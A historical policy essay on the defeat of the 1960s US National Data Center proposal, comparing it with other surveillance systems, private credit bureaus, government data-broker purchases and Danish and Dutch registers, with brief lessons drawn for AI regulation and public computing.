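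The quarrel went on after the hearings. Johnson asked a group of officials whether Kaysen's proposal was feasible, and in November 1966 they could not agree on where to put the Center. In August 1967, Joseph Califano, a special assistant to Johnson, asked the Budget Bureau to study merging related statistical work in the Commerce and Labor departments. Schultze told Zwick that proposing to combine the Census Bureau with the Bureau of Labor Statistics would be "a good means of killing the data center." Schultze evidently still wanted the Center a year after the hearings, which weakens the claim that nobody in government did. But he also believed that a fight between two agencies could destroy it, even without Gallagher's opposition.

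### When the plan ended

The proposal was still under consideration in mid-1968, later than either date Yorsz gives for its end. He says that the idea died for practical purposes in the autumn of 1966, and that it "more or less officially died" in March 1967, when Gallagher announced Schultze's promise to hold off. But on May 16, 1968, Bowman's deputy, Paul Krueger, sent Bowman a memorandum on the proposal, with the draft bill attached. The bill would have put the Center in the Commerce Department, where it would have assembled and kept agencies' data and given outside researchers access without identifying anyone. In a review for Congress dated June 14, Chartrand still called the underlying question unresolved and described what the Center would do "according to current planning." The story that the N.Z. Press Association carried in May called the situation a stalemate.

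The record is thin after that. According to Kraus, the proposal disappeared in 1969, and by 1970 the Office of Management and Budget, the Budget Bureau's successor, was doing no work on it. It makes sense to date the end of the plan's two versions separately. Schultze gave up the large file on everyone in February 1967, when he met with Gallagher. Officials were still considering the smaller center in the middle of 1968, and it lapsed over the next year or so without anyone having to cancel it.

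Yorsz also blames the Vietnam War and the 1968 election. He says the war worsened in late 1967 and left a demoralized bureaucracy with no enthusiasm for answering Congress. But Bowman started drafting his bill in late 1967. The war could better explain the delay the following spring, when Zwick, who had become director in January, told Gallagher that other priorities would hold up the plan. The war may have been one of those priorities, but that is only a guess.

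Yorsz says that Richard Nixon's administration came in with a clear philosophy against centralization, but its 1969 welfare and job-training bills included a national welfare data bank and a national job bank. Representative Jackson Betts of Ohio asked the same privacy questions about them. The change of personnel probably mattered more than the new administration's philosophy. Schultze had left in January 1968, Zwick's successor took over in January 1969, and Bowman retired the same year. A plan that depended on three or four people could not easily continue after they left, whereas a large agency that wanted the Center for its own work would have kept asking for it.

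Later events support this explanation. In August 1970, Nixon appointed a commission to examine the problems that had led to the plan, including data storage and access, but it did not recommend any reorganization. Officials and members of Congress proposed merging statistical agencies several times in the 1980s and 1990s. None of the mergers happened, and one working group dropped the idea because it would have saved very little money.

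### Systems with stronger sponsors

If the data center failed because it had weak backing, systems that raised similar fears but had stronger sponsors should have survived. Four systems from the same period allow a rough comparison.

The FBI opened its National Crime Information Center in January 1967, six months after Gallagher's hearings. Police departments used it to check by computer whether a person was wanted or a car was stolen. It was built to look up particular people, which the National Data Center's planners had promised never to do. The FBI drew protests from Congress when it began adding criminal histories in 1971, but the system is still running.

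New York's State Identification and Intelligence System came up at Gallagher's hearings. Chartrand's summary calls it "carefully developed" and treats it as a model project. The hearings badly damaged the proposal for a statistical center but left this actual intelligence system unharmed. The state merged it into a new criminal justice agency in 1972. Its survival is weaker evidence than the FBI's, however, because Congress had little say over a state's police records.

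The Army kept computerized files on people and organizations involved in protests. The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974) reports that Congress learned of the system from a magazine article, not from the Army, and that the subcommittee's staff discovered other federal data banks "often by the merest chance." Gallagher wrote to the Secretary of the Army in January 1970. The Army said that year that it would destroy the computer file, and in 1971 the Defense Department restricted the collection of information on civilians.

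The General Services Administration, which handles buildings and equipment for other federal agencies, began planning a computer network called FEDNET in 1972. It would have given agencies affordable computing and could have grown as they needed more. In 1974, members of Congress attacked it as Big Brother. Vice President Gerald Ford said privacy protection was not yet good enough to stop people from using FEDNET to probe into individuals' lives. The Office of Management and Budget also expressed concern, and the plan failed. The *Washington Post* reported that officials at the General Services Administration were astonished by the fuss, much as Dunn had been eight years before.

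| System | Sponsor and its money | Stage when critics objected | Opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Center | A small Budget Bureau office; no request to Congress for funds | Proposal | Congress, press, doubters at the Census Bureau | Lapsed |
| FBI crime system | The FBI, with its own budget | In use | Congress, mainly over criminal histories | Survived |
| New York police system | A state agency, with state funds | In use | Little at the 1966 hearings | Survived in a larger agency |
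| Army protest files | The Army, with its own budget | In use, but secret | Congress and press | Army agreed to destroy the computer file |
| FEDNET | General Services Administration, with its own budget | Planned | Congress, the vice president, the White House budget office | Failed |

The comparison supports the view only in part. The two police systems survived, but the Army and the General Services Administration both backed down, though they were far bigger than Bowman's office. The size of the sponsor doesn't explain much. It may matter more whether the sponsor needed the system for its main work. Police look people up every day, but the Army didn't need files on protesters to fight a war. FEDNET also lost the support of the White House budget office, which had sponsored the Center.

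Four cases are too few to test this pattern, and such patterns are easy to find once you know how each case ended. The systems also differed in other ways that could explain the results. Catching criminals was a more popular purpose than improving economic statistics. The police systems were already running, which made them harder to stop, although the Army's file was also running and was still stopped. Anyone who thinks that Congress and the press stopped the Center can fairly count the Army's file and FEDNET as two more systems that alarm stopped.

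This view leads to a less hopeful forecast for AI than the one that credits Gallagher. Alarm should be able to stop an AI project that only a few officials want, especially if other agencies would lose by it. It should rarely stop one that a powerful agency or company needs for its main business, though it may bring new rules. The Army's protest files are a reason not to rule out stopping such a project. Someone using this history to judge whether hearings could halt a particular AI system would therefore look first at who depends on it and how much they would give up to keep it, and only then at how many editorials oppose it.

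## The view that other databases took its place

Lenders, insurers and employers, like police departments, needed files on named people, and private companies had compiled such files for decades. According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, the most startling discovery of the 1966 hearings was that credit bureaus already had the public under surveillance while Congress was worrying about a government database. Some historians conclude that Gallagher stopped the Center but not what it would have made possible, because other organizations built up the same kind of records, connected them and eventually sold some to the government.

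### Warnings at the time

In testimony that Holt quotes, the RAND computer specialist Paul Baran told Gallagher's subcommittee that "a multiplicity of large, remote-access computer systems, if interconnected," could also deprive people of their privacy, even if the data were not all in one building. Suppose a tax office has the Adams family's income, a county office has the value of their house, and a department store has a record of how promptly they pay. Anyone who wants all three facts has to ask in three places, which was the protection Vance Packard valued. If one terminal can search all three files, the user gets the combined record in minutes, though nobody has stored it in one place.

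Baran therefore wanted rules about connections between systems. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy* (1966) reprints his request for "sensible, precise ground rules" on searches across systems. He hoped experts would work these out before such connections became common. In *Remarks on the Question of Privacy* (1967), a talk to a workshop on mental health records, he predicted that organizations would connect their systems to save money and improve performance, and that the shared systems would at first lack adequate safeguards.

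Baran's *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967) also discussed private companies that would rent out computing over communication lines. Computing was becoming so cheap that the line was now the main expense. A company could combine its own users' traffic on one line, but separate companies could not legally share a line, which favored the largest firms. Baran proposed removing that advantage, licensing the computing profession to protect privacy, and letting systems exchange data freely. These aims partly conflicted, because free exchange would help small firms compete but also make files easier to combine.

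Gallagher made a similar point to *Look* in 1968. He compared data banks to the early railroads and telephone companies, which had taken years to join into national networks. Welfare departments, hospitals, credit bureaus and police departments were putting their files into hundreds of small centers, he said, and "they can be linked." So Gallagher, who had done the most to stop the Center, did not believe that stopping it had removed the danger. According to Kraus, a Senate survey begun a few years later found that the federal government alone had 858 data banks, with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals.

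Arthur Miller, the law professor who had attacked the Center in *The Atlantic*, wrote in 1971 that the victory over it was "largely a Pyrrhic one." Acker, who quotes the remark, explains that Miller was worried about computerized records in industry as well as in government. Miller seems to have used "Pyrrhic" loosely, to mean that the victory had achieved little. Holt uses the same word to make a stronger charge, that Congress ended up creating what it was trying to avoid.

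### What the historians argue

This view combines a technical claim and a political one, either of which could be true without the other. The technical claim is that networks made a central database unnecessary, so refusing to build one could not protect people for long. The political claim is that Congress focused on the government and left credit bureaus, insurers, marketers and later internet companies free to collect what they liked.

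Margaret O'Mara makes the political claim in a 2018 *New York Times* article, excerpted in History News Network's *The End of Privacy Began in the 1960s*. She blames the reformers' choices to demand openness about data instead of limits on collecting it, and to pass laws for government but not for private industry. In the mid-1960s, she points out, no law restricted what personal data anyone could collect, and regulators had mostly ignored targeted marketing because it was so inexact. Computers then made it much more powerful. Her argument doesn't depend on the Center's defeat having caused anything, because Congress could have stopped the Center and restrained companies as well.

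Holt ties the outcome more closely to the Center's defeat. She argues that fear of the state "blinded legislators" to the dangers of private collection, and that corporations took the Center's place. She says she is not recommending government control instead. Her evidence is the hearings, the House report and magazines of the time, which show what worried Congress but not why companies acted as they did.

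One of Holt's quotations may not support her argument. Senator Edward Long warned in 1967 that the Center's planners might create "a form of Frankenstein monster" if they considered only the government's interests and ignored "individual, private interests." Holt treats this as an unheeded warning about private control of data, but it reads more naturally as a plea to protect the people whose records the Center would hold.

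Acker observes that the 1966 hearings paid very little attention to insurance companies, credit bureaus, polling firms and advertising agencies. She argues that by not creating the Center, the government left room for companies to collect and combine data for their own benefit. She supports this by tracing the development of shared computers, databases and networks, each of which gave private firms new ways to gather and combine records. These developments followed the Center's failure, but that doesn't show the failure caused them.

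The sociologists Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, start instead by asking why the United States has no central, integrated system for collecting data, when modern states count, classify and watch their populations. They too describe a vacuum, but say that "already-existing private capacities" expanded to fill it, and that the government came to depend on data systems that private organizations manage. The Center's defeat cannot have created capacities that already existed. Bassney and Clemens draw on the three reports, three congressional hearings and the archives of the people and companies involved.

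### How credit files became national

Credit reporting is the best-documented case, and it began long before the Center was proposed. *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America* (Hunt 2005) traces it to the late nineteenth century, when local merchants began pooling what they knew about their customers. A trade association formed in 1906 developed common procedures, formats and definitions so that bureaus in different cities could exchange files. It also sold its members a private currency for buying reports from one another. The association had fewer than 100 member bureaus in 1916, 800 by 1927 and about 2,200 at its peak in 1965.

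The association said that by 1960 its members together covered every consumer in the country who borrowed money, though even the largest bureaus had files on people in only a handful of cities. A lender in Ohio could get a report on someone who had just moved there from Texas, because the local bureau could buy it from the one in Texas. The bureaus did this with filing cabinets, telephones and the mail. This strongly supports the technical claim, because bureaus with common formats and a way to pay each other had achieved national reach without a central store or computers.

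But computers then led the industry to centralize. Credit Data Corporation opened the first computerized bureau in Los Angeles in 1965, and Lauer says this immediately set off a race among its competitors. Banks were starting to offer credit cards across whole regions and wanted larger files in electronic form. Most bureaus were in small towns and could not afford the equipment, so the largest ones bought others and linked their automated offices. By the 1980s, three companies, now called Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each had files on borrowers throughout the country. Gallagher's comparison with the railroads was good, except that a few firms absorbed most of the business after the local bureaus linked up. Linked bureaus could cover the country without central stores, but companies built central stores anyway because they were cheaper and more convenient for large customers.

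These companies also faced the John Smith problem that Morris Hansen of the Census Bureau had raised against the Center. Lenders report on accounts, so a bureau has to compare names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers to decide which accounts belong to the same person. The business grew despite matching errors. Hunt cites a 1989 study that found other people's information in a little over 10 percent of credit reports.

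By 1989, the three companies had some 400 million files on about 180 million Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hearings on Credit Privacy Begin Today*. They used their data not only for lending decisions but also for risk scores and marketing programs that predicted people's behavior, according to an article in Financial History (2017). In 2017, a breach at Equifax alone compromised the data of over 145 million people, a figure the chairman gave in the Senate Banking Committee's *An Overview of the Credit Bureaus and the Fair Credit Reporting Act*.

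### What Congress did about private files

Acker is right that Congress hardly looked at private companies in July 1966, but it soon began to. Two years later, Gallagher's own Special Subcommittee on Invasion of Privacy (1968) examined how the Retail Credit Company investigated people for employers, insurers and lenders, and it held another hearing that year on commercial credit bureaus. A 1971 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, lists three more sets of hearings by other committees before Congress passed that act in October 1970.

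The note also describes a television experiment that helped the cause. In 1969, CBS News invented a company, rented a mailbox for it, and wrote to twenty credit bureaus requesting reports on people picked at random from telephone books. Ten bureaus sent reports. CBS broadcast the result alongside an interview with the head of the bureaus' trade association, who said only legitimate lenders could get reports.

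The act gave people the right to know when a credit report had counted against them, to learn what was in their file and to dispute it. Bureaus had to delete most negative information after seven years. Congress regulated these companies four years before it passed the Privacy Act, which covered the government's own files but left out private business. It is therefore hard to argue that lawmakers overlooked private files.

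O'Mara's criticism holds up better than Holt's, because most of the new rights let people see and correct information that a bureau had already collected. In 1989, the credit companies were selling information for direct-mail advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforced the act, had found no grounds to stop them, and an unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times that the act did not directly address the practice.

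Fear of the Center does not seem to explain this leniency. Sarah Igo's essay in The Hedgehog Review (2015) shows that critics in the 1960s saw intruders everywhere, including corporations, hospitals, universities and marketers. Long's book was subtitled *The Invasion of Privacy by Government and Industry*. History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* attributes the narrow scope of the 1974 law partly to a free-market outlook. Some senators thought a government commission investigating a company's records would be as bad as the Army's surveillance of protesters. Ozer (2025) also blames the choices of the 1970s, when the country settled for weak procedural safeguards that accommodated both business profit and government surveillance.

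### Buying what the government may not demand

The clearest example of a restricted capability returning by another route is more recent and involves location data. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a cellphone provider. But many phone apps and advertising companies also collect locations. If a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal information, buys those records, an agency can buy them from the broker without going to a judge. The agencies reason that the warrant rule limits what they can force a company to hand over, not what they can buy.

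On March 18, 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel told a Senate hearing that the bureau buys commercially available information that agents can use to track people's movements (Security Magazine, *The FBI Buys Data to Track Movement, Location History*, 2026). The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* also names the Drug Enforcement Administration and parts of the Department of Homeland Security as heavy users of such data. In a presentation to California's privacy agency that spring, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) estimated that the federal government spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and possibly billions, on data from brokers. The range is wide because the public knows little about these purchases.

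Congress had anticipated part of this problem. Senator William Proxmire said in 1970 that the credit reporting act would keep the personal information in a credit file from government agencies unless a court ordered its release. That protection applied to credit files and did not stop agencies from buying location histories from other sellers half a century later. In 2024, the House passed a bill to ban such purchases, but it did not become law. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill from 2026, would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data from brokers. According to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations*, no court has tested the legal basis for the purchases. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls on Congress to make federal law enforcement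 disclose what data it buys and how it uses them.

### Whether the Center's defeat caused any of this

If companies had moved into a space that the Center left empty, credit reporting should have grown faster after the plan lapsed around 1969. The available figures, from Hunt and the *Duke Law Journal* note, do not show this:

| Year | Credit reports issued | Average yearly growth since the previous figure |
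|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | 60 million | |
| 1967 | 97 million | 7% |
| 1989 | 450 million | 7% |
| 2005 | 1.1 billion | 6% |

The last total assumes that bureaus issued 3 million reports every day of the year. These are rough industry figures, too far apart in time to show changes in pace. Hunt also says that the number of reports rose tenfold in the thirty years before 2005, which implies only about 110 million in the mid-1970s. The business must therefore have grown slowly for several years after the Center lapsed and much faster later. That fits the spread of bank credit cards. In 1968, customers owed stores nearly six times as much revolving credit as they owed banks, but by 1978 the amounts were about equal.

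Austria, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Germany and Australia also had credit bureaus early on, and private investors or lenders started at least 25 more in Europe, Asia and Latin America in the 1990s. According to research that Hunt summarizes, bureaus tend to appear where people move often and borrow more. Americans did both, so private credit files would almost certainly have become national whether or not the government built a data center.

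The defeat could have caused private data collection only if at least some people who used private files would have been willing and able to use the Center instead. A lender could not have used it, because lenders wanted to know whether a particular person paid his bills, and the Center would have released only totals and other results that identified nobody. The FBI could not have used it to follow a suspect either, unless the planners or their successors had broken their promises, and in that case Gallagher would have been right to stop the Center.

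Market research is the most plausible exception. Kraus notes that the number of market and survey research firms was growing in the 1960s and that businesses wanted more statistics for planning. Carl Kaysen's task force would have let qualified outsiders use the Center for a fee. A carmaker that wanted to know how many families in a county could afford a second car might have bought a table from the Center instead of paying for a survey. So the country may have lost a public alternative to private data collection. But in their essays, Holt and Acker name no company that started gathering data because the Center did not exist, and better public tables might have encouraged marketers to collect more by showing them where to look.

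The fight over the Center could also have had a political effect by distracting Congress from companies. The hearings of 1968 to 1970 suggest that, at least at first, it instead drew attention to the credit bureaus. The image of Big Brother as a government official may have outlasted those hearings and made later lawmakers too lenient with internet companies. This is hard to test, and the free-market views that *America's Privacy Policy* describes would also explain the leniency.

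Bassney and Clemens's point about dependence is harder to dismiss, since federal agencies clearly rely on private data. But the FBI avoids the need for a warrant by buying location records, and that requirement has nothing to do with the Center. The purchases are good evidence that agencies look for another source when a rule blocks the first, but poor evidence that companies collected the data because Congress had rejected a statistical center forty or fifty years earlier.

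Private files, then, mostly grew at the same time as the dispute but for separate reasons. They would probably have grown even if the Center had been built, and the country would then have had both the government's linked files and the companies'. Stopping the Center achieved less than Gallagher's supporters hoped, but it probably did not create the private data industry or make private surveillance worse.

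This history gives reason to doubt any limit on AI that applies to only one owner or site. Suppose Congress forbids a federal agency to train a model on combined tax and benefit records. A contractor could train a similar model on data from brokers and sell the agency its predictions. To prevent this, the law would have to cover anyone who trains such a model, or forbid the agency to buy the results, much as the 2026 surveillance bill would restrict government purchases. A ban on one company's largest model would leave its competitors free to build their own. How soon the capability returned would depend on whether someone else had the data, the chips and a paying customer. Credit bureaus already had the data and the customers, but not the computers, before Congress heard of the Center.

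## The view that a supervised public center should have been built

Companies and federal agencies kept adding to their files after the plan for the Center lapsed, so Americans still faced most of the risk that had worried Gallagher, without getting the statistics the Center would have produced. People who hold this view think Congress should have set strict terms for the Center and then let it open. In the 1960s those terms were scattered through the planners' replies to their critics, the privacy annex to Carl Kaysen's report, and lists of safeguards that circulated in Congress.

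### The defenders' case

Edgar Dunn's fullest reply appeared in *The American Statistician* in February 1967, in the article where he conceded his "gigantic oversight." He explained that he wrote his review for government statisticians, who all assumed that privacy would be protected. In the reasons Kraus quotes, Dunn said that rules against revealing anyone's answers had long been basic to federal statistics and had been "phenomenally successful," and that no statistical program could succeed without the public's trust. An agency that leaks people's answers will get fewer and less honest ones next time, so it has a selfish reason to keep them secret.

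This is a good argument for trusting the Census Bureau but a weaker one for trusting the Center. Raymond Bowman had told Kaysen's task force that the Center should not collect data from the public itself. If the Center leaked data, any household that then refused to cooperate would be turning away a Census Bureau interviewer.

Kaysen defended the plan that spring in *Data Banks and Dossiers*, an essay for *The Public Interest*. He wrote that his colleagues had taken on what they thought was a necessary and "totally unglamorous task" and had not expected a controversy. He granted that a data center carried risks, but thought them unlikely enough that better economic and social policy would outweigh them. Weighing benefits against risks is sensible, though he put no figure on either. His comparison also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, since better unemployment figures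 help nearly everybody a little, while a leaked file can make one person lose a job.

The Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both houses of Congress, tried to describe the gains. Senator Herman Talmadge of Georgia chaired four days of hearings in May and June 1967. In its report that August, as Chartrand summarizes it, the committee expected a better system to produce information on productivity, prices and income, and to help officials design programs. For example, to learn whether a job training program works, someone has to compare what the trainees earned before and after it with what similar people earned who never enrolled. One agency has records of who enrolled, and the Social Security Administration has records of what everybody earned. If nobody is allowed to match the two, officials have to track down the trainees years later and ask them what they earned. The committee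 could recommend a better system, but it had no power to send a bill to the floor.

Richard Ruggles told the same hearings that people feared the misuse of information more than they objected to its existence. His claim that a central file could improve protection had some merit, since Senator Long's survey had found confidentiality rules that agencies did not enforce, and one well-run office is easier to inspect than twenty careless ones. But under Ruggles's own plan, each agency would have kept its tapes and sent the Center a copy. Careless agencies would still have held their files, and the copies would have given thieves another target. The Center could have improved protection only by controlling how the agencies handled their own records, or by replacing the exchanges of data that already took place among them.

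The American Statistical Association liked the idea of a center but thought Kaysen was going "too far, too fast." In 1967 it asked the government to make sure that confidential data were safe. A. C. Rosander, a former federal statistician, criticized the task force more harshly in 1970, faulting it for skipping the details of confidentiality and for promising savings it had not substantiated. Both criticisms were compatible with building a center after more thorough planning.

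### How supervision would have protected people

By 1968 the debate had produced a fairly full list of protections. Chartrand gives eight, ranging from stronger laws to a trained staff that would rewrite each user's request to fit the rules.

In the 1960s, each agency had its own law or custom about who could see its data. The Center's defenders wanted a single disclosure rule for all agencies, with shared criteria for deciding who needed which data. Kaysen's annex called for Congress to write the rule as a general statute, and said Congress could easily separate economic and social data from the personal histories in a personnel or police file. Such a statute would have answered the complaint that Bowman could not say which files the Center would exclude, but it would also have let a later Congress loosen the protection of every file at once.

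Users would have received results instead of records. The staff would have withheld any figure that described only one or two families, and could have released percentages instead of amounts. These checks would have stopped most nosy outsiders, provided the staff kept track of earlier answers that someone could subtract from new ones, but they would not have stopped the staff themselves. Chartrand reports a common claim of the time that anyone who wanted to break into the Center would need a machine, a code book, a set of instructions and a technician, all of which the Center itself would have had.

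Sampling would have protected the most people. If the Center kept one family in a thousand, an official with a grudge against a particular family would have only one chance in a thousand of finding it there. Sampling would also have sacrificed detail, since a county of 5,000 families would supply about five, too few to reveal anything useful about the county. The file on each sampled family could still be as complete as Ruggles had wanted.

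Title 13, the Census Bureau's confidentiality law, was the model for criminal penalties. Such penalties deter an employee who is curious or open to a bribe. Herman Miller, who ran the bureau's population division, wrote in 1968 that there had never been a scandal over the misuse of census records.

There had been no scandal because the worst case was still secret. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war. The next year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson made the documents public in 2007. The penalties in Title 13 would not have prevented the disclosure, because Congress had changed the law. Representative Jackson Betts of Ohio warned the House of this weakness in August 1967, saying that legal safeguards would not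 stop "an overzealous bureaucrat or autocratic government" from using a data center against its detractors.

The biggest gap in the official proposals was that none combined linked records with a supervisor outside the president's control who could shut the work down. Under Kaysen's plan, the White House would have supervised itself. Gallagher's subcommittee preferred an independent commission, but it would have had no linked records to supervise. A center with both might have addressed Gallagher's worry about what an innocent center could turn into, at least as long as the supervisor stayed independent.

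### What the country did instead

Supporters of a supervised center have to show that Congress and the agencies would have built one, and the later history of federal statistics makes this doubtful. A study group under President Jimmy Carter recommended a stronger statistical policy office to coordinate data collection, but nobody carried out its recommendations. In 1995, Representative Stephen Horn of California introduced a bill to combine the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas tried again in 1997 with a bill for a commission on the statistical system, but the full Senate never approved it. Kraus mentions no privacy campaign against any of these plans, so the agencies' independence seems to have been enough to block them.

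Cost was another problem. The *Interim Report of the Select Committee on Small Business United States Senate* agreed with Kaysen that federal statistics needed a new organization. But only a quarter of federal reports and records were automated, and the committee warned of the "enormous initial costs" of computerizing the rest. It preferred to give more responsibility to the Census Bureau and the General Services Administration. Dunn's $260,000 would have paid for copying existing tapes, so a center built on his budget would have held only the data that agencies had already put on tape.

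Some of the center's expected benefits came without it. Between 1967 and 1973, the Census Bureau and the states set up a program that combined census figures with tax, Medicare, birth and death records to estimate local populations. For the 1982 economic and agriculture censuses, the bureau saved close to $70 million by taking data on small businesses from existing records instead of mailing four million questionnaires. Joseph Duncan and Theodore Clemence wrote in 1981 that Kaysen's recommendations had been "simply a relabeling of the status quo" of the time.

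That goes too far, because although the bureau was doing some of the matching that Kaysen wanted, outside scholars still had no single place to ask for it. In 1992, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that the bureau could not count the population mainly from existing records in 2000, because getting access to the records and matching them to one another were both formidable obstacles. Denmark had carried out a census entirely from its registers in 1981.

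The United States has since adopted parts of the supervised model one at a time. In 1994, the Census Bureau opened the first of its secure rooms, where approved outside researchers analyze confidential records and staff check the results before releasing them. A bill that Horn introduced in 1996 would have put eight statistical agencies under the same confidentiality rules. Congress passed a law with that aim in 2002, which set prison terms of up to five years for people who disclose the data.

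In 2017, the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking, a bipartisan body that Congress had created, unanimously recommended a National Secure Data Service. The service would link records temporarily for approved projects rather than keep them in a warehouse. This is close to what Dunn had proposed in 1965. In 2022, Congress authorized a trial at $9 million a year for five years. Dunn had expected his services to cost about $10 million a year once they were fully running, which would be more than $90 million in 2022 prices, or about ten times the trial's annual budget.

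### Linked registers abroad

Denmark began giving every resident a personal number in April 1968, while Bowman's deputy was still circulating a draft bill for the Center. Danish agencies use the number in their files, so they can match records without the trouble telling one John Smith from another that Morris Hansen had predicted. Approved researchers work with records in which a code replaces the number. They analyze the records on the statistical office's computers and may take away only results.

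Researchers have used the registers to answer questions they could not have answered with a sample. In 2002, Kreesten Madsen and other Danish epidemiologists published a study of whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They linked vaccination and psychiatric records for all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998, and found no higher risk among vaccinated children. Only 738 of the children had a diagnosis of autism or a related disorder. A sample of one child in a thousand would have included about 537 children and, on average, fewer than one diagnosed case. The sampling that Charles Schultze conceded to Gallagher in 1967 would have ruled out research like this.

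Denmark has also had a serious failure. In 2015, a Danish health institute mailed the statistical office two unencrypted discs containing health data and personal numbers for more than five million people, nearly the whole population. The post office mistakenly delivered them to a Chinese visa center in Copenhagen. An employee there opened the envelope and took it to the statistical office, and no harm is known to have followed. The rules about what researchers could take away did not cover mail between government offices.

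The Netherlands is building a more ambitious system, the Macroscope, which will link social, cultural and digital data across the whole population. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Netherlands to Build the World's First Population-Level Research Infrastructure*, the Dutch Research Council has granted €16.8 million for it. Fourteen universities, the national statistical office and the national library will take part. Researchers will be able to analyze coded records for approved purposes but never copy or remove them. The system should be fully running in 2030. The university coordinates the project, so its announcement is evidence of the builders' intentions, not of how well the protections will work. The grant also understates the cost of building such a system, because the Macroscope joins two research networks that the country had already built.

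The clearest warning also comes from the Netherlands. Before the Second World War, the country had unusually complete population registers that recorded religion. The German occupiers used them to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were killed. The registers were only one reason for that toll, but the resistance thought them important enough to bomb the Amsterdam registry in 1943. Canon Hamilton had asked about this danger in his 1966 sermon at Washington Cathedral. Denmark's experience suggests that a stable democracy can run linked files for decades with few disasters, but it offers no protection against a government that wants to use the files for something else.

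### Public computing

People now make the same argument about AI, where compute is the scarce resource. *Public computing* means compute and data that a government pays for and opens to researchers or small firms under set rules. Its supporters think it disperses power better than blocking the leading companies would. They say a public facility lets more people build and test AI systems, whereas a blocked project may reappear elsewhere.

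Four programs show how governments have approached this:

| Program | Size and money, as planned | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years in 2023; a pilot opened in January 2024 on federal machines and donated services | US researchers and teachers, and some small firms with federal grants |
| CalCompute (California) | A 2025 law created a group to plan a public computing cluster, if the legislature provided money | For the planners to propose, with the University of California as the preferred host |
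| AI gigafactories (European Union) | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each; a €20 billion fund announced in February 2025 | Researchers, start-ups and larger companies |
| Genesis Mission (US) | A November 2025 executive order to join the Energy Department's supercomputers and federal scientific data in one platform | National laboratories and approved outside partners |

The European sites are the only ones in the table with a stated number of chips. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta expected to have more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of that year. One gigafactory would have about a thirteenth as many, and all five together would have less than two-fifths. Chips differ in power, so the comparison is rough. It probably also understates the gap between public and private computing, since it compares a plan for several years ahead with one company's expected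 stock in 2025.

A public facility also has to share its chips. If a site with 100,000 chips serves a thousand projects equally, each gets 100. That is enough to study existing models, train small ones and teach students, but far too few to compete with the companies that build frontier AI. To produce a rival model, the managers would have to give most of the chips to one or two teams for months. They would then be choosing the new leaders and turning nearly everyone else away. A public facility of this size can spread skills and independent research widely or add a competitor at the frontier, but it cannot do much of both at once.

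Theodore Woolsey, the health statistician who thought data banks were oversold, raised a related problem in 1970. He argued that a data bank was unfair because not everyone would have access to it or even know the data existed. Published tables reached everybody at the same time. Public computing favors the well informed in the same way, since users have to know about the program, qualify for it and write a good application. The program's managers could reduce the problem by requiring users to publish what they build, so that people who never applied would get some of the benefit.

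Public facilities may also strengthen the companies they are supposed to balance. The American pilot depended partly on gifts. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, pledged $30 million in technology and services, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud computing credits. Companies can stop giving when a pledge runs out. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced agreements on the Genesis Mission with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. A government that buys its own machines doesn't need gifts, but it becomes one more large customer for the same few chipmakers. Its purchases may widen access to computing without making the supply of chips any less concentrated.

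The other objection, made by Gallagher's witnesses, is that a public facility concentrates power in the state. It applies most directly to the Genesis Mission, which puts machines, data and decisions about access under one cabinet department. Much of the data concerns physics, materials and energy, so the privacy danger is smaller than it was with the Center's tax tapes. But an administration could give computing time to its friends and deny it to critics, or use the platform for purposes that Congress never discussed. A public computing program could avoid that by leaving the assignment of computing time to a board that the president cannot dismiss, and by publishing who got time and who was refused.

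## What the dispute put into privacy law and what it left out

In May 1974, Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill to put every public or private organization that kept a system of personal records under an independent Federal Privacy Board. The Privacy Act that President Gerald Ford signed that December 31 gave Americans rights over their federal records, but it created no such board and did not cover private companies. The fight over the Center helped produce those rights, but the board and the coverage of private companies were left out mostly because of the bargaining over Ervin's bill.

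### From the hearings to the Act

The fight over the Center led Congress to count the government's files. Kraus describes how concern in Congress shifted from what computers might do to how much information agencies already held. Senator Edward Long's survey, published in 1967, counted more than three billion records on individuals. *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974), the House Committee on Government Operations' report on the House bill, credited the survey with identifying systems that a law could regulate. But Long had been investigating wiretaps and other surveillance before he heard of the Center, so he might have counted the files anyway.

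The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is more loosely connected to the dispute. The House committee wrote that the act dealt with many of the abuses that Cornelius Gallagher's subcommittee had uncovered in its 1968 hearings on credit bureaus, but the committee was praising one of its own subcommittees, and other committees had held hearings too. The credit act did shape the Privacy Act. Relyea (2002), in *The Privacy Act*, a history written for Congress, notes that the Privacy Act lets people see and correct their federal records much as the credit act let them see and correct their credit files.

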